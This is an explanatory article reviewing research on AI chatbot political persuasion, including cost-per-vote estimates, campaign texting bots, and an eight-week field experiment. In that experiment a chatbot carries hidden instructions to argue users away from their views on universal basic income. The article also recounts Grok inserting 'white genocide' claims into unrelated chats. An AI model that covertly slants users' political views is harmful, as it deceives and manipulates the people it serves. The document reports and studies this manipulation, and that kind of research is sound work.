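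They also call the result a cost per vote, although the effect is on support for a tuition policy. Votes for a presidential candidate would probably cost more. Lin and colleagues recorded a 2-point rise in stated votes for Harris. If the same conversations had that effect, they would cost roughly $115 to $175 per vote, assuming none of the effect faded.

Reaching large numbers of people is harder still. Of the 8,253 people who saw the $1 offer, fewer than one in 100 typed two messages. Prolific has only about 110,000 active American users, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. The researchers estimate that a month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and persuade 21,000, while showing the Meta offer to 130 million adults would persuade 57,000. The two rates are nearly equal, at about 5 people per 10,000 reached for the video and 4 for the chatbot.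 The researchers' conclusion that video is easier to scale is much stronger if the median expert's answer is used, because the video would then persuade 70 per 10,000.

In their later benchmark of newer models, Chen and colleagues found that chatbots persuaded about one and a half times as many people as a video did. That improvement raises the share who accept the message but doesn't make anyone more likely to click on the advertisement.

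### Eight weeks with a covert advocate

Users of a popular chatbot start chats themselves, so the company that runs it doesn't have to pay for conversations. The company could change the chatbot's instructions to make it favor one side. In May 2025, xAI's Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about unrelated subjects such as baseball, and people soon noticed. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, reports a field experiment that tested a subtler approach.

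The researchers built a chatbot platform with web search, voice and other features of commercial products, and emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Fewer than one in 1,000 enrolled. Participants could bring over their preferences from the chatbot they normally used, and they spent four weeks getting used to the new one. In August 2026, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups:

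- The covert group (1,422 people) used a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone without conditions.
- The control group (1,106) used the same chatbot without those instructions.
- The overt group (632) also used the ordinary chatbot, but had one openly persuasive conversation about UBI in the final survey.

The hidden instructions allowed the chatbot to raise universal basic income (UBI) once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the conversation already touched on a subject such as jobs, taxes or automation. Velez and colleagues chose UBI because many Americans have no firm view of it, it appeals to some people in both parties, and money and work come up often in ordinary chats. They paid every participant $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

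At the end, 2,566 people rated three statements about guaranteed incomes, had a chat within the survey, and then rated the statements again. The chat was about UBI for the overt group and about autumn for the others. The researchers estimated the covert effect from the first ratings, counting the overt group as extra controls because its members had used only the ordinary chatbot up to that point.

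| Outcome, in the direction the chatbot argued | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to UBI (SD) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| The same, on a five-point scale (points) | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month (pp) | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (16.9 to 24.9) |

For the hypothetical vote, Velez and colleagues counted supporters of the $1,500 payment as voting for it and everyone else, including neutral people, as voting against it. They chose this analysis after seeing the data.

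The covert effect is statistically significant only in the preregistered one-sided test, which counts only movement in the expected direction as evidence of an effect. None of the seven weekly surveys detected an effect. The estimated overt effect is about ten times as large, but the covert estimate is so uncertain that the true ratio could be nearer five or much higher than ten.

The timing also favored the overt conversation. The researchers measured its effect immediately, while someone in the covert group might have last read about UBI weeks earlier. In the British policy experiments, about 40 percent of a GPT-4o conversation's effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded as much, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, or four times the covert effect. They had planned a second survey four weeks later but canceled it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how long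 either effect lasted.

### Adjusting for exposure

The covert chatbot raised UBI in only about 3.4 percent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of its users had not seen UBI mentioned. The researchers then gave everyone on the platform an economic news story and suggested economic questions. This created more opportunities for the chatbot to raise UBI, but 40 percent of the covert group had still not seen it mentioned by the end.

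A mention didn't always contain an argument for the assigned side. Sometimes the chatbot hedged, especially when it was supposed to argue against UBI. Among people who completed the final survey, assignment to the covert group raised the share who had at least one conversation with an argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. To estimate the effect on the people who had such a conversation because of their assignment, the researchers divided the effect by that share:

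effect of receiving the message = effect of assignment ÷ increase in the share who received it

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

The adjustment assumes that the hidden instructions affected people's views only through conversations that argued a side. If hedged mentions also persuaded people, some of the 0.034 came from those mentions, and 0.07 overstates the effect of the conversations that argued a side.

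The adjusted effect is still only about a fifth of the overt one. If lower exposure alone explained the tenfold gap, people who received the covert message would have moved by 0.36 SD, and the effect across the whole group would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. Lower exposure therefore accounts for a factor of two, and the remaining factor of five arises because the covert message had less effect on those who received it.

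One likely reason is that people read so little covert argument. The sentences that named UBI came to a median of 54 words in a covert conversation and 212 in the overt one. People who received at least one covert argument had between two and three such conversations on average, so they read roughly 150 words about UBI over the eight weeks. If persuasion were proportional to word count, their views should still have moved by about 0.25 SD, so brevity alone doesn't explain the result. But if 60 percent of that effect then faded, about 0.10 SD would be left, which is within the margin of error of the adjusted estimate (0.00 to 0.14).

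Some evidence suggests that fading mattered. Among people who had a conversation where a mention of UBI would fit within a day of the final survey, the effect of assignment was 0.10 SD, or 0.14 SD after adjusting for exposure. But people were not randomly assigned to have such a conversation in that period, so those who did may differ from the rest.

Velez and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive conversations had a larger effect. They used each person's chats from before the experiment to predict how many openings the chatbot would get to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted openings had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but their views moved no further. This is only weak evidence that extra conversations have no effect, because the study could easily have missed the expected difference. If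 every conversation had contributed equally to the 0.034 SD effect, the two groups would have differed by only about 0.03 SD.

An earlier test on the same platform suggests that covert instructions, which the UBI experiment also used, can work when people discuss the subject at length. Unlike in the UBI experiment, the researchers made sure the subject came up, by paying participants to talk with the chatbot about social media for about a week in July. Half the participants got a version with hidden instructions to emphasize social media's benefits for mental health, and the rest got a balanced version. The first group ended 0.17 SD more favorable to social media than the second. The difference was 0.10 SD three weeks later, and by the end of September it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero.

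### What users noticed

Even brief mentions made some users suspicious. Compared with the control group, the covert group rated the chatbot 0.13 SD higher on "trying to persuade me" and 0.12 SD higher on bias, and was 0.11 SD less willing to recommend or keep using it. Covert persuasion thus changed users' opinion of the chatbot more than their opinion of UBI.

Users did not act on these suspicions during the study. The covert group sent about as many messages as the others and reported about the same trust in the platform. But the researchers were paying them to use it, and customers who can switch to a rival for free might leave sooner. The overt conversation was far more noticeable, rated 1.55 SD higher for trying to persuade and 1.28 SD higher for bias than a chat about autumn. A company that argued more forcefully to increase its influence would also be easier to detect. Outside auditors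 could send a chatbot the same questions every week and look for changes in its answers.

Suspicion of chatbots can reduce persuasion, as can familiarity with them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment on perceived political bias, warning people that a model favored the other party cut its effect by up to 28 percent. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A Light-Touch AI Literacy Intervention Helps Protect against AI Political Persuasion*, found that a little education about AI also gives people some protection. Most experiments instead present the chatbot as neutral or let participants assume it is. Hedrih points out that people may think a chatbot more neutral in a scientific study than they would elsewhere.

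A 28 percent reduction would still leave the overt conversation with an effect of 0.26 SD, more than seven times the covert effect. A reduction of that size also can't explain why the covert effect was so small. Participants knew from the consent form that they might encounter persuasive information, but if this warning had reduced the covert effect by 28 percent, the effect without it would still have been only about 0.05 SD.

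### What a more determined company could do

Velez and colleagues made several choices that should have helped the covert chatbot. They chose UBI as the subject, which gave the chatbot more chances to bring it up and on which views are easier to move than on abortion or a presidential candidate. Economic problems came up in 1.8 percent of conversations on the platform and everyday money and work in 4.5 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for immigration and 0.04 percent for abortion. Participants also had a financial reason to keep chatting, and the researchers added features to steer them toward the economy.

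Other design choices also limited how persuasive the chatbot could be. It tried to persuade participants on only one subject and wrote only a sentence or two about it. The researchers changed its instructions but did not train it to persuade, although further training made models more persuasive in the British experiments. Participants had used the chatbot for four weeks, and people who have relied on the same assistant for years might trust it more. A company could also slant the sources its chatbot retrieves, which might be harder to notice than an argument.

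The experiment is therefore good evidence about one restrained method, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if a company slanted answers on dozens of subjects for years. Such a company would reach more people on more issues, though auditors would also have more chances to discover the slant.

When Velez and colleagues tested persuasive conversations about UBI with Prolific participants, the effects were 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. The overt conversation had a smaller effect, 0.36 SD, among the registered voters in the field experiment. The two tests also differed in other ways, but the gap is consistent with a suspicion raised by Lin and colleagues' referees that volunteers from survey panels are unusually easy to persuade.

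### How often people raise politics

A chatbot has its best opportunity to persuade when a user brings up politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) covers 250,000 American conversations with Claude from one week in late September. About 5.75 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51 percent were about elections or voting. In 0.01 percent, or about 25 conversations, the user asked whom or what to vote for. On the platform used in the UBI experiment, about 0.7 percent of conversations were about the midterms.

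Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day about 10 percent of American conversations with Claude touched on politics and more than 5 percent were about elections or voting, roughly ten times the September share. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* put the share at just over 1 percent in the weeks before the 2024 election, though that figure also includes use of Claude through other companies' software.

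The share of conversations that are about elections is a poor measure of the share of people who have them. Suppose everyone has 20 conversations a week and 0.51 percent of conversations are about elections. If those are spread at random, almost 10 percent of users have at least one in a week, but if a few enthusiasts account for most of them, the figure could be below 1 percent. To estimate exposure among voters, researchers would need to count the users who had at least one such conversation over the whole campaign.

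Surveys can estimate how many people use chatbots, but their questions often cover more than elections. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, cites a Pew Research Center survey in which about half of American adults reported using chatbots and 42 percent of those users searched for information with them. That is about a fifth of adults, but most of their searches presumably have nothing to do with elections.

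*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis from August 2026, found that most people who ask Claude about politics want information, such as where a candidate stands, and few ask for a recommendation. It also recounts press reports of voters who photographed their ballots and asked a chatbot to help fill them out. The experiments with and without facts showed that information can persuade, so an answer can affect a person's vote even if they didn't ask for a recommendation.

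Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask for help with a decision in judicial races, ballot measures and other low-profile contests. Canvassers and advertisements have also had their largest effects in these contests. So the rarity of exposure is a better reason to expect little influence on a race for president or governor than on one for county judge. A voter who asks about a county judge on Election Day has sought out the answer, has few other facts to weigh against it, and may vote within the hour.

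### Campaigns that text first

Campaigns can also start the conversation. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes a growing number of campaigns that used chatbots to text voters before the midterms. Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, used one although he called himself "personally pretty against AI". Such chatbots work from material that the campaign has approved, can hold thousands of conversations a day and record what voters care about, and some also try to change voters' minds.

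Tadepalli cites one campaign in which 1.7 percent of the targeted voters replied, and 10 to 20 percent of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Among 10,000 voters, that is 170 replies and 17 to 34 long conversations. If every reply led to a conversation as effective as those with Lin and colleagues' pro-Harris bot, the campaign would gain between three and four stated votes. The true number is probably lower, since many people who reply will stop after a message or two, and supporters may be the most likely to answer. Texts are cheap enough that a campaign might still find them worthwhile.

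### Why nobody has seen it happen

Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive outside studies as inside them, there should be signs by now, since every campaign and intelligence agency can use it. He looked at the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans did about 90 percent of that spending and lost badly. If the advertisements had changed minds late in the race, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that none of the five operations in OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such operations spread.

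His explanation is that studies test persuasion in "easy mode". Participants have volunteered their attention, whereas a canvasser has to keep people from closing the door. Participants also probably don't hold their views very strongly and treat the chatbot as a trusted source.

The advertising evidence has three weaknesses. It concerns AI-generated videos, whereas the large effects in the experiments came from conversations. Parties also don't choose their spending at random, and a party that is doing badly may spend more. Finally, polls are too imprecise to detect small effects. If campaigns had texted a fifth of all voters, with the reply rate above and a 2-point effect on those who replied, the total effect on a candidate's vote share would have been less than 0.01 percentage points, which is undetectable with a polling error of four points. The same calculation still supports his main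 conclusion, though, because an effect that small hardly matters.

A month earlier, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (Linch, 2026) took a similar view of current systems, placing AI within the human range at social influence, but argued that it could soon exceed that range. Linch's disagreement with Tadepalli depends partly on what counts as persuasion. Tadepalli treats getting attention as an obstacle that keeps a skilled persuader from its audience. Linch defines persuasion more broadly and counts capturing attention as one of the skills, so a more capable AI could get better at that too. The chatbots in these experiments had little chance to show this skill because the researchers recruited their audience for them.

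### Counting voters

No published field trial yet seems to have measured a persuasive chatbot's effect with turnout records or election results. One reason is that so few people reply to the chatbot that a trial would need a huge sample. Suppose researchers text a random half of a group of voters and compare their turnout with that of the untexted half. If 1.7 percent reply and the conversation raises their turnout by 2 percentage points, average turnout in the texted half rises by only 0.034 percentage points. With turnout near 50 percent, reliably detecting that difference would take about 68 million voters.

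Researchers could avoid most of this problem with the method that Kalla and Broockman used for canvassing. The researchers would text everyone, then randomly assign only the people who reply to a conversation about voting or one about something else. The trial would then need only about 20,000 replies, which would take about 1.2 million texts. The estimate also depends on the share of voters whom such a campaign reaches, which researchers could measure from the reply rate.

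This design works for turnout because election offices record who voted. For candidate choice, researchers would have to assign whole precincts to receive the texts and compare vote counts, as Coppock, Green and Porter did with digital advertisements. The average would again include the people who never reply.
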